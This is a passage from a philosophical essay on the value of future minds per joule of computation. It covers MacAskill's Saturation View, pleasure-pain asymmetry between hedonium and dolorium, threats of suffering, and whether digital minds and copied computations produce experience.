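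The second defence is also incomplete. A life full of varied joys and equally varied pains can be barely worth living overall, and enough such lives could cover most of the possible kinds of experience. MacAskill accepts that, if experiences are the units of value, a world of these "rollercoaster" lives might be better than one of uniformly excellent lives, and he doesn't find that repugnant.

The upper limit on value also rules out extreme gambling. Suppose a sure outcome $B$ is worth 60% of the maximum, and the alternative is a gamble that is worth nothing if it fails. Since no prize can exceed the maximum, the gamble has a lower expected value than $B$ whenever its chance of success is under 60%. On the total view, a large enough prize can justify giving up $B$ for a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning it.

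### What remains of welfare efficiency

This example uses invented numbers and ignores spillover between types. A civilisation can create 100 lives, each requiring the same resources. Lives of one type have welfare 10 each, and lives of nine other types have welfare 9 each. The civilisation could create 100 copies of the best type, with a total welfare of 1,000, or ten lives of each type, with a total of 910. Let $w$ be the total welfare of all lives of one type.

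| Value of each type | 100 copies of the best | Ten of each type |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ (the total view) | 1,000 | 910 |
| $100(1-e^{-w/100})$ | 100 | 597 |
| $10{,}000(1-e^{-w/10{,}000})$ | 952 | 906 |
| $100\ln(1+w/100)$ | 240 | 647 |

With a limit of 100 per type, the copies reach nearly all the value their type can have, and variety is worth about six times as much. With a limit of 10,000, a hundred copies are far below the limit, so copying is better, as it is on the total view. The last row has diminishing returns but no limit, and variety is still better, so a preference for variety doesn't require a limit. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked why MacAskill hadn't used a logarithm, which has none. Without a limit, though, enough copies would be worth more than the varied world. In the last row, it would take about 6,400 copies to match the varied world's value of 647.

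Efficiency still determines where the first resources go. With the limit of 100, the best type's first life adds 9.52 and its second adds 8.611, slightly more than the 8.607 added by the first life of any other type. The first two lives should therefore be of the best type, and the next nine should be one of each other type. After that, each new life should be of whichever type adds the most, and for 100 lives the best division is ten of each. MacAskill makes the same point in his reply to comments, where he says that one begins with the experience that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, and that a second copy is worth almost as much as the first.

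Larger differences in efficiency delay the switch but don't prevent it. Suppose hedonium produces a million times as much welfare per joule as ordinary human lives, and no other types are available. With an exponential formula like the ones in the table, human lives become the better use of the next joule once hedonium has about 20 times the welfare that would bring it halfway to its limit. With the function from the nine-cell example, the figure is 999 times. From then on, most of the energy goes to human lives, because they need far more of it to reach the same illumination. Under the exponential formula, by the time human lives are halfway to their own limit, they have received nearly 50,000 times as much energy as hedonium. So a rich enough civilisation that accepted the Saturation View might spend little of its energy on the most efficient design.

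How rich it would have to be depends on where the limits are. MacAskill suggests, for example, that it might take $10^{36}$ copies to get halfway to a limit. On Bostrom's estimate of $10^{25}$ digital minds per star, each living for a century, one star would take 10 trillion years to support that many, far longer than the Sun will shine. The whole Virgo Supercluster would take a year. With limits this high, someone who accepts the Saturation View should fill a single solar system in almost the same way as a total utilitarian would.

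At the largest scale, the theory makes the best future harder to reach. MacAskill points out that a future with only joyful, very diverse lives might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, if all those lives developed from human ones and most of the landscape consists of AI or alien experiences.

### Variety as a good that everyone shares

MacAskill suggests that variety could be a moral public good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it has what they wanted, whether or not they helped pay for it, so people tend to contribute too little.

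This could happen with the hundred lives in the illustration. Suppose a hundred people each choose their own type of life, the limit is 100 per type, and everyone counts one unit of the world's value as equal to 0.01 units of their own welfare. If everyone else has chosen the best type, a person who switches gives up 1 unit of welfare and raises the world's value by 8.6, which they count as only 0.086. So nobody switches. But moving to ten people in each type would raise the world's value by 497, which each person counts as 4.97. Everyone would prefer that arrangement, including the ninety people who would each give up a unit of welfare.

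Each of them would still rather be one of the ten who keep the best life. Governments usually solve such problems with taxes, and Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that would work as well. Telling people what kind of life to live would be much more intrusive than taxing them, but a government could instead use taxes to create new minds of the missing types.

### Better for no one in particular

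The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. Moving to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody's better, and he thinks this can't be justified to the person who loses, because no one in that world benefits from its variety. He quotes Bostrom's claim in *Deep Utopia* that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

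*The Reified Referent*, a later post on the EA Forum, gives a version of the example in which nobody loses. Two people in sealed rooms will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal, while in the second, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world. On the Saturation View, the first world is better, and *The Reified Referent* argues that this makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who can see both rooms.

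MacAskill replies that the value of variety was always a claim about the pattern of welfare in the world. Under a strict Pareto principle, nature, art and knowledge would also have no value beyond their effect on welfare. He adds that choosing a varied life makes some of its moments worse than they could have been, but no one can validly complain on behalf of those moments, because the life as a whole is richer.

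The first reply works for people who already value such things, but a hedonist doesn't. The second is weaker, because variety within a life benefits the person living it, whereas no one person benefits from variety across separate lives unless all beings are in some sense one. MacAskill finds that idea appealing but doesn't want to rely on it. The objection is also awkward for the total view, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. *The Reified Referent* admits that this is puzzling, but answers that a sum counts only what people actually feel, while a discount for repetition depends on something nobody feels.

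### Inequality

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out that the theory could favour inequality. If a billion people live equally good and similar lives, more of that kind of life may add little value. Extra resources might then do the most good if they all went to one person, who could become the world's only tycoon.

MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but he says welfare is not part of a type, so making someone better off adds no variety unless the nature of their life also changes. When variety stays the same, inequality is either neutral or bad, depending on how one converts welfare into intensity. He compares the remaining cases to preferring an unequal society with great art to an equal one with none.

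This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a tycoon's life really would be different. In the formula with a limit of 100, once a type has total welfare of 300, one more unit adds only 0.05, compared with nearly 1 for a type that doesn't exist yet. The theory could therefore favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones. MacAskill gives this as a major reason for treating experiences, not whole lives, as the units of value, since someone with a common life can still have a new experience.

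### Distant lives and infinite worlds

On the total view, we can compare two possible future populations without knowing who else exists. Philosophers call this separability, and it fails on any theory where variety in the world as a whole has value. Critics find it strange that the value of creating a happy person now could then depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived, or on aliens we will never detect.

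MacAskill replies that other lives affect how much value a life adds only if they are similar enough to it. If two populations are different enough, their values add up. Even among similar lives, value can grow almost in proportion to welfare until the numbers become enormous. One of his suggested functions is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its limit. He also thinks that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

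Tobias Häberli, commenting under MacAskill's post, thinks critics may fairly test the Saturation View on enormous populations, because the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on them. At that scale, a deep and happy life could add almost no value because similar lives exist elsewhere, even if nobody here knows about them.

MacAskill's replies don't remove the trade-off in choosing the limits. If the limits are low, a monoculture is bad even on one planet, but distant duplicates can easily reduce the value of lives here. Raising the limits protects ordinary judgements, but then a solar system of copies is nearly as good as the same amount of welfare in varied forms.

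Infinite universes make the problem worse. An infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every type of life infinitely many times. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that even murder would then make no difference to how good the world is. The Saturation View does give every universe a definite value, whereas on the total view a universe with infinitely many good and bad lives may have no definite total. It also implies that adding a few new kinds of good life to an infinite monoculture improves it.

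MacAskill says in the draft that we may well live in such a universe. One option is to accept that a fully illuminated world is perfect and cannot improve. He leans instead towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so that one more good life adds an infinitesimal amount of value. This would at least make saving a life better than not saving it. But infinitesimal gains never outweigh ordinary ones, so anyone who gives some probability to an unsaturated universe would make almost every decision as if they lived in one.

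### Copying whole communities

Another objection is that Homogeneity may be impossible as MacAskill describes it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that if friendship and love are part of welfare, exact copies of one person cannot all be as well off as the original. The original loved particular people who don't exist in the copied world, so the copies are either deceived about their relationships or have nobody different from themselves to meet. An apparent preference for variety may be a belief that varied company makes people's lives go better.

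This may explain much of the discomfort with copying one person, but it still allows copying a whole community. In the illustration above, the varied world could consist of ten identical communities, each with one life of every type, and its value would still be 597. The Saturation View therefore allows much repetition if the repeated unit is diverse enough. Another commenter suggested that even copying one person might be acceptable if that person's life included friendship, scholarship, art, athletics and every other major kind of good experience.

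The disagreement then depends on how finely to divide the landscape into types. If an improved Earth covers most of the types that matter, copying it is close to the best possible future. If there are trillions of trillions of types, as MacAskill suspects, copying one Earth leaves out nearly all of them. But the finer the divisions, the more value the theory seems to assign to collecting slight variations. MacAskill has no independent way of measuring how different two experiences are, and leaves open whether one exists.

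### Varied torture and cheap suffering

Bad experiences are the hardest case for the theory. In Diverse Hell everyone suffers a different torture, while in Uniform Hell everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. If the theory treats bad experiences the same way as good ones, it can imply that Diverse Hell is worse, even though Diverse Hell contains slightly less suffering. MacAskill weakly shares the intuition that it is worse, but several commenters reject it. He replied that one could count all suffering as a single type, so that its variety would make no difference.

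That change doesn't help with what he considers the strongest objection to his view, which he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If the badness of suffering levels off, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can make the world better. Häberli points out that torture is just as bad for its victim when others have suffered the same thing. A commenter on MacAskill's replies worried that factory farming would count for less, since so many animals suffer in similar ways. With limits as high as $10^{36}$ copies, though, their suffering would count almost in full, because the number of farmed animals that have ever lived is far below the limit.

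MacAskill could hold that the badness of suffering adds up without limit while the value of good things levels off. But preventing the worst outcomes would then take priority over almost everything else, however unlikely those outcomes were. On this view, a guaranteed galaxy full of misery could be better than near-certain bliss with a tiny chance of something even worse than that galaxy.

MacAskill argues that any theory with a lower limit on value can give too little weight to added suffering if it also tells people to maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. An act would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion miserable lives in the second. If the second universe is close enough to the lower limit, those trillion lives reduce its value by less than the one good life adds to the empty universe,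 so the act has positive expected value. MacAskill would set the limit so low that such cases almost never arise, but he accepts that the problem remains in principle.

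## The view that suffering changes the calculation

Hardware that can run hedonium could presumably also run its painful counterpart, dolorium. The value of a future full of optimised matter therefore depends on how much of each it contains and how the good of one compares with the bad of the other. Shulman expected a joule spent on pleasure to yield as much of it as a joule spent on pain would yield of pain, so the total would be positive whenever people made more hedonium than dolorium. Some critics doubt that the comparison makes sense, and others think that no amount of bliss could make up for the worst suffering.

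### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman expected by default that $H = D$, where $H$ is the pleasure per joule of hedonium and $D$ is the pain per joule of dolorium. If a feeling matters only when a mind can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, then pleasure and pain have the same hardware requirements. Any evolutionary pressures that made pain stronger in animals don't constrain a designer.

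*Hedonic asymmetries* (Christiano, 2020) gives another evolutionary reason why great pleasure is hard to reach. An animal that wrongly feels rewarded will keep pursuing something useless, which is a much worse mistake than wrongly avoiding something harmless. Animals therefore evolved safeguards against unearned pleasure, such as boredom, but a designed mind could do without them.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in a comment on Shulman's post that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there is no reason to expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. Gwern added that if pain goes with disordered states and pleasure with ordered ones, creating and maintaining pleasure will use up more negentropy.

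Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage, and damaged bodies are more disordered than healthy ones, but artificial minds need not copy this arrangement. He added that pain is so easy to induce by stimulating nerves because heat or pressure at one spot is a reliable sign of harm, so evolution could connect certain nerves to pain fairly directly. Good things are harder to identify, so their connections to pleasure are less direct.

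Shulman has the stronger argument in this exchange if feelings depend only on what happens inside the computer. A computer running agony has to be just as orderly as one running bliss. Even if bliss did need more order, the extra energy might be tiny. If it required erasing 10 trillion more bits every second, the extra power needed at the Landauer limit and 300 K would be $3 \times 10^{-8}$ watts, about a millionth of what each mind would use if 700 brain-equivalents ran on 20 watts.

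Gwern's objection is stronger for minds that want the outside world to be a certain way, because most arrangements of the world would frustrate them. The rarity of happy minds also matters if nobody is aiming at pleasure. If most possible minds suffer, careless designers will probably create more suffering than happiness, even if $H = D$.

### What a unit of pleasure is

Knutsson (2017) accepts that beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans do, but thinks $H = D$ is too unclear to assess. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce as many "fearons", or units of fear, as "pridons", or units of pride. Nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each.

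If the unit of pleasure is made twice as large, a joule of hedonium produces half as many units, so $H$ halves while $D$ stays the same. $H = D$ can therefore hold at only one exchange rate between pleasure and pain, and anyone who claims that $H = D$ needs a reason for using that rate.

One of the main proposals in the literature is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that a being can detect. Experimenters could perhaps ask people to report such changes, but Knutsson thinks it is unclear what would count as one in a fish, let alone in optimised hardware. A machine built to have as many as possible could also register a huge number without suffering especially severely. A measure that made $H$ equal to $D$ might therefore fail to reflect what matters morally.

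He adds that $H$ and $D$ measure rates of production, not intensity, so $H$ could equal $D$ even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to develop the hardware and software, and pain might be easier to engineer than pleasure.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022) criticises Shulman for assuming symmetry without justifying it. That seems fair, although he did present it as a default. Having no reason to think that either feeling takes fewer resources to produce doesn't give us a reason to think that they take the same amount. Someone who knows so little should take seriously both the possibility that $H$ is ten times $D$ and the possibility that $D$ is ten times $H$.

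### Choices and neuron counts as a common measure

In support, Shulman wrote that the symmetry seems to hold if we use data such as agents' choices and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved in a feeling. Knutsson asks how the existing data show this.

One could call a pleasure and a pain equal if an agent would just barely accept the pain to get the pleasure. By this measure, human choices suggest that pain has a wider range of intensity than pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that for most people, no emotional event is worth torture of the same length. Shulman can reply that human pleasures are much weaker than hedonium's would be. But if so, human choices also give little evidence that $H = D$.

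The choices of artificial minds could be more relevant if they reflect what those minds feel. Tomasik notes that anyone can program a computer to print that an experience is worth being tortured for. Even human choices are an imperfect guide to welfare, since some people inject drugs with needles that may carry HIV.

Choices may also fail to reveal where pleasure ends and pain begins. Tomasik considers a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1 and doesn't discount the future. Wherever the neutral point between pleasure and pain lies, the program is indifferent between two rewards of 0.5 and a reward of 0.7 followed by one of 0.3. If the neutral point is 0.5, the second option contains a pleasure of 0.2 and an equal pain. If it is 1, both options consist entirely of suffering, and each adds up to −1.

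Letting a being choose whether to go on existing would help to locate the neutral point, below which a life of suffering is worse than nothing. But evolved beings may cling to life regardless of how it feels. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who calls this "existence bias" and thinks humans will do almost anything to prolong their lives.

Neuron counts have a different problem, which is that comparing how many neurons it takes to produce equal amounts of pleasure and pain requires already knowing which amounts are equal. Assuming that equal numbers of neurons produce equal amounts of feeling would make the argument circular.

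The best support for Shulman comes from comparing what pleasure and pain do. Tomasik lists processes such as judging a situation, learning from it, remembering it and planning what to do next. In most of these, pleasure and pain have opposite effects. For example, pain makes an animal less likely to repeat an action, and pleasure makes it more likely. Hormones and bodily reactions are less symmetrical, though they may not be what makes feelings matter. The symmetry is a reason to expect pleasure and pain to need similar hardware, but it doesn't show how much pleasure would make up for a given pain.

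### Suffering that nothing makes up for

Tomasik finds it plausible that some possible mind could have a pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. He still holds that no amount of happiness can cancel out extreme torture, because preventing such suffering is urgent in a way that creating happiness is not. He imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and bliss roughly symmetric. It seems obvious to him that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree.

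The survey by Caviola and colleagues suggests he may be right about the button, since two blissful minds out of three is only 67%, below their participants' average threshold of about 75%. But nine blissful people for every tortured one would have satisfied the average participant. If the bliss in that survey was as intense as the torture, a threshold of 75% implies that pain counts three times as much as pleasure, which still allows many trades.

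Toby Ord objects that Tomasik replaces other beings' feelings with his own tastes, like someone who thinks mushrooms are bad for everyone because he dislikes them. Tomasik replies that no being has a single scale for weighing pleasure against suffering. A person in agony might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, while the same person in ecstasy might accept endless suffering to prolong it. Someone calm could agree to be tortured for a reward, but would regret it once the torture began. Tomasik sees no impartial way to choose between these judgements and sides with the person in agony.

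He suggests using consent to decide which pains pleasure can outweigh. Pleasure can outweigh a pain if the person would agree, at every moment of it, to continue for the sake of something later, but nothing can outweigh a pain that the person would at any moment give up everything to stop. This answers another of Ord's objections, that it would be strange for a slightly more intense pain to be infinitely worse, by drawing the line where the sufferer would stop consenting.

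However, someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no selfish reason to consent to it, so the rule might forbid creating a paradise that required one. Tomasik therefore considers asking whether the sufferer would consent if they were going to experience all the world's pleasures and pains themselves. Readers also pointed out that one could reverse the rule and approve any trade that a person in ecstasy would accept. He admits he rejects this version because of his moral intuitions, so consent alone doesn't explain why suffering should have priority.

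Shulman suggested that pleasures might be intense enough that combining them with great pains would be "satisfying on balance". The Center for Reducing Suffering asks who would be satisfied, when some of the beings involved say that nothing could compensate them. Unlike declining to create new happy beings, making that trade overrides someone's judgement.

Shulman also expects that someone who had felt the extremes of both bliss and suffering would give suffering less weight than people do now. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds that most people are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest bliss, so more experience could lead them to give suffering either more or less weight. It mentions Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many unusually blissful states but still denies that pleasure is a positive good. One person's report is weak evidence, but it shows that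 not everyone who experiences intense pleasure concludes that it is a positive good.

None of this makes hedonium bad in itself. Tomasik sometimes thinks that creating many wonderful experiences would be good, though not urgent, if there were no risk. But on his view, a galaxy of hedonium would not justify creating one mind in unbearable pain, so a project to build it would have to carry almost no risk of creating such a mind.

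### Pleasure as the absence of need

A more radical view is that pleasure has no value of its own. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) proposes that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving to change it. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, as in hunger, boredom or pain. On this view, pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but deep contentment is just as good as ecstasy. Gloor draws on Buddhism and Epicurus, who described the goal of a happy life as an undisturbed mind.

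Gloor asks you to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. You could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, but you would first have to walk through the cold for a minute, and you would remember nothing afterwards. He thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed if you are content there. Many people would probably agree, but a hedonist can say that they are only being lazy or care too much about remembering the pleasure. The example helps defend people who don't seek more pleasure, but it is weaker evidence that more pleasure would be worthless.

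On Gloor's view, a contented mind is already as good as hedonium. He also thinks that tranquilism naturally extends to unconsciousness, which contains no cravings either. Empty space would then be as good as hedonium and would use no energy. Optimised matter could still improve things by relieving existing cravings, but there would be no reason to create new minds to enjoy it.

Gloor presents tranquilism as an account of the value of experiences, not a complete moral theory. People's goals may matter too, so someone could accept tranquilism and still support making some hedonium because existing people want it.

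Others reach a similar conclusion about new minds from the Asymmetry in population ethics. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes this as the view that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one has no positive value apart from its effects on others. MacAskill asks why creating a flourishing life shouldn't be good if creating a life of suffering is bad. On average, participants in Caviola and colleagues' survey also saw adding a blissful person as an improvement.

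### How the weight on pain changes the total

Suppose it takes $w$ units of pleasure to make up for one unit of pain. With $Q_H$ and $Q_D$ again standing for the energy spent on hedonium and dolorium, Shulman's formula for the total becomes

$$V = H Q_H - w D Q_D.$$

If $H = D$, the total is positive only when $Q_H / Q_D$ is greater than $w$. The last column below takes $H$ and $D$ to be 1 unit per joule:

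| Weight on pain | Hedonium needed to offset 1 J of dolorium | Dolorium's share at break-even | Total from 99 J of hedonium and 1 J of dolorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 J | 50% | 98 |
| 10 | 10 J | 9.1% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 J | 0.1% | −901 |
| No amount of pleasure is enough | None suffices | 0% | Negative |

With a weight of 10, even a future with 5% dolorium would be good overall, but with a weight of 1,000, the future's value would depend almost entirely on preventing dolorium.

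If $H$ and $D$ differ, the break-even ratio is $wD/H$. Someone who demands ten joules of hedonium for each joule of dolorium might therefore think that pain matters ten times as much as pleasure, or that a joule can produce ten times as much of it. Knutsson objects to Shulman's proposal to classify utilitarians by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium, because two people could refuse the same trade while disagreeing with Shulman about different things.

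Averaging over uncertain weights for suffering gives different results depending on whether the value of pleasure or the value of avoiding pain is held fixed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that avoiding a unit of pain is worth as much as a unit of pleasure, and a 1% chance that it is worth 1,000 times as much. If a unit of pleasure always has a value of 1, avoiding a unit of pain has an average value of about 11. If avoiding a unit of pain always has a value of 1 instead, a unit of pleasure has an average value of about 0.99, so the effective weight on pain is only about 1.01. A small chance that suffering matters enormously is therefore decisive only if the value of pleasure is held fixed.

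The total could also be negative without any dolorium. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it may motivate future beings if competition continues. Suppose 50 joules go to hedonium and 50 to working minds that produce a thousandth as much net pain per joule as dolorium would. The total is 49.95 with a weight of 1 on suffering, 49.5 with a weight of 10, zero with a weight of 1,000, and negative at any higher weight.

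### Threats to produce dolorium

Hardly anyone would want dolorium for its own sake, but someone might threaten to make it. Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, argued that large amounts of hedonium are most likely if powerful groups care about pleasure and pain, but that those groups would also be the easiest to extort with threats of dolorium. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain, such threats would be useless, but nobody would have much reason to make hedonium. The expected amounts of hedonium and dolorium would therefore rise and fall together.

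Another commenter asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Threats and trade have a similar structure. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have \$10,000 each, and Alice can spend \$500 to destroy all of Bob's money. She demands \$1,000 not to do it. If Bob pays, both end up better off than if she carries out the threat, just as both sides gain from a trade. But Bob would have been better off if Alice had never threatened him.

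That difference affects how often people make threats. A successful trade encourages more trade, but giving in to extortion encourages more extortion, so potential victims have a reason to refuse. Victims may also retaliate. If Bob would respond by destroying \$2,000 of Alice's money, carrying out her threat would cost her \$2,500. Since extortion makes people worse off on average, most have an interest in preventing it, although each may leave the work to others.

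A successful promise of hedonium also produces hedonium, whereas a successful threat produces no dolorium because the victim gives in. Suppose a group has 100 joules for hedonium, and a rival threatens to spend 5 joules on dolorium unless it receives 10. If the group gives in half the time, and the rival carries out a fifth of the refused threats, the expected result is 95 joules of hedonium and half a joule of dolorium. With $H = D = 1$, the expected total is 94.5 if dolorium has a weight of 1, 90 if the weight is 10, and −405 if it is 1,000. Most of the loss comes from giving in when the weight is 1, but nearly all of it comes from the threats carried out when the weight is 1,000.

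So even if promises are as common as threats, or more common, threats remain a problem for people who give suffering great weight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that even a small risk of executed threats could remove most of the future's expected value if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce. It leaves open whether rival groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, and whether that system would last. It recommends trying hard to prevent the threats even if this requires sacrifices.

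## Whether experience grows with the hardware that runs it

Estimating how much welfare a joule of computing yields requires a rule for how much experience a given computation produces. Engineers can measure operations per joule, but nobody can measure how much feeling those operations produce, or whether they produce any. People who agree about all the physics can therefore disagree about welfare per joule by many orders of magnitude.

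### Whether a computer could feel anything

Functionalists think experience depends on what the parts of a system do and how they interact, so a computer that worked the way a brain does would feel what the brain feels. Others think experience also depends on something about living tissue. If they are right, even the most efficient computer might produce no welfare, at least if welfare requires experience.

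Functionalists often appeal to a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* also uses. Scientists replace your neurons one by one with silicon chips that behave exactly as the neurons did. You behave as before, and still say you see bright colours. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, your experience must have either vanished at one chip or faded without your noticing. Chalmers finds both implausible. The philosopher John Searle suggests you might notice but be unable to say so, because the chips control your voice.

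Most of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* side with Chalmers. Their median probability that a computer could have subjective experience in principle was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. Their median probability that anyone will ever create a digital mind was 73%. The first figure is more relevant to what matter could produce, because the second also accounts for the possibility that catastrophes, laws or decisions not to build such minds will prevent them. Both figures may be higher than experts in general would give, since the sample leaned towards people who find digital minds plausible. Participants also thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer to be capable of experience. This is less encouraging for hedonium, which would lack much of what a brain simulation preserves.

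In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to combine 13 views of consciousness instead of choosing one. Their model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system has an internal model of itself or can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts judged which indicators each system had, and the model calculated how much those judgments should raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious on each view. The researchers then averaged the results, giving more weight to the views that a panel of 13 experts found more plausible.

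Shiller and colleagues started every system at a one in six probability of consciousness and arrived at 85% for humans, 49% for chickens, 8% for the large language models of 2024, and 0.6% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed fixed scripts. According to Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, the 8% is within the 5–10% range that Chalmers suggested for language models in 2023. But Shiller and colleagues warn against treating their figures as real probabilities, because they chose the starting point mainly to make the differences between systems easy to see. The strength of the evidence is more informative. Their evidence about language models was 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they weren't, so someone who started at 50% should end up at about 30%.

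The language models did best on the views that emphasise complex thinking and humanlike behaviour, and worst on those that emphasise biology and control of a body. For chickens, the pattern was roughly reversed. Hedonium made of little more than reward circuitry would probably do badly on all four. Therefore, the more a designer strips away from a mind, the less sure someone who spreads their confidence across these views should be that it feels anything.

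### Whether two copies have two experiences

Suppose a computer feels pleasure when it runs a certain program, and someone runs the same program on a second computer. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are now two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or only one, which he calls Unification. If Unification is right, the second computer uses more matter without adding any pleasure.

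Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. And if the universe is infinite, chance processes have probably already produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure.

His other main argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation as 2.7 K. In a large enough universe, a few unlucky observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 K. If Duplication is true, accurate readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones, so our reading is good evidence of the true temperature. But if Unification is true, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so experiences of the wrong reading are about as common as experiences of the right one.

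In 2008 a mailing-list contributor signing as Bruno called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". He was right that a view can have terrible implications and still be true. Bostrom defends the argument on the grounds that the question gets part of its meaning from ethics and from reasoning about evidence, since the physical facts about two identical brains are the same on either view. The argument from evidence is harder to dismiss, because anyone who believes the universe is infinite because of astronomers' measurements has a reason to reject a view that would make those measurements worthless.

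### Splitting one computer into two

If Duplication is true, it must be possible to say when one mind becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind and a virtual world for it to live in:

1. Draw an imaginary plane lengthwise through every wire and component, with no current crossing it.
2. Slide a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
3. Move the two halves apart.

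There are two computers at the end, so there are two experiences. The second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because neither drawing an imaginary plane nor moving apart two machines that already work independently would add one. Before the insulation went in, current blocked in one half of a wire would have flowed through the other half, but afterwards each half would respond only to its own inputs.

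The amount of experience therefore depends on how many independent computations are running, and thicker wires or stronger currents add nothing. A builder could split a wasteful machine into two minds without using more power by letting each half carry half the current. But each half has to erase its own bits, so a machine already at Landauer's limit has no spare energy to split.

Bostrom next considers splitting only parts of the computer. If the signals rejoin after every component, each logic gate has a twin, but a single gate's work is far too simple to produce any experience. As the separate stretches get longer, each eventually does enough on its own to support a fragment of experience, which then occurs twice. Some computers guard against errors by running a calculation on three processors and taking a majority vote. By Bostrom's reasoning, a mind on such a machine would have one experience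 if the processors voted after every operation, but three most of the time if they voted once an hour. A hedonist could therefore almost triple the pleasure from the same hardware by checking for errors less often.

When a computer's parts are unreliable, whether it ran a program can depend on how its logic gates came to give the correct outputs. Suppose each gate is correct with a probability of 99%, and by luck every gate is correct throughout a long run. If the errors would have come from a separate device that switches sound gates off, and the device never did so, the computer ran the program normally. If the device did switch gates off, and their random outputs happened to match the correct ones, the computer only mimicked the program.

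The difficult case is a gate that is inherently right 99% of the time. Reducing the reliability of such gates in small steps eventually leaves pure noise, which runs no program. Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience vanishes at one exact level of reliability. He concludes that the quantity of experience shrinks gradually, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same as a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are. One could instead say that there is no fact about whether such a machine runs the program. Bostrom replies that fractions would then usefully refine a concept too imprecise for these cases.

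Fractions probably won't matter much for real hedonium. A thousand of these gates have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of all being right, and a mind would need vastly more operations, so its builders would have to use reliable hardware. But the idea weakens Chalmers's argument for digital minds. If experience can shrink in quantity while feeling exactly the same, yours could fade away as chips replaced your neurons, and there would be no change for you to notice.

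### What this means for a future of copies

If Duplication is true, a trillion copies of a blissful mind contain a trillion times as much bliss as one, so the total view counts all of it. MacAskill points out that if Unification is true, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy that differs only in the shade of one background object adds as much as the original did. He tried basing the Saturation View on Unification but decided against it, because the best future would then consist of lives that differ only trivially.

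These variations might take few resources. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could support $10^{38}$ digital minds at a time. Giving each a different label takes 127 binary digits, since $2^{127}$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. The minds would have to experience the difference, but seeing 127 points of light in the background, each on or off, might be enough. For a mind with humanlike senses, that would add almost nothing to the resources needed to run it.

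A mind that feels only pleasure cannot contain such details. If it can be in 1,000 distinguishable states, then under Unification there can be at most 1,000 different experiences of that kind in the universe, however many machines produce them. Unification would therefore be a much greater problem for hedonium than for a civilisation of digital people.

### Whether large minds feel more than small ones

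A builder can also use extra computation to make each mind larger. Whether that helps depends on $\alpha$ in the earlier rule that a mind's welfare is proportional to $c^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is now computation. The table shows three ways to divide the computation of 100,000 human brains. Each small mind is a hundred-thousandth of human size, roughly the ratio of a honeybee's million neurons to a human's $10^{11}$. Welfare is given in multiples of one human-sized mind's welfare.

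| How welfare grows with computation | One giant mind | 100,000 human-sized minds | 10 billion bee-sized minds | What does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than proportionally ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 316 | 100,000 | 32 million | Many tiny minds |
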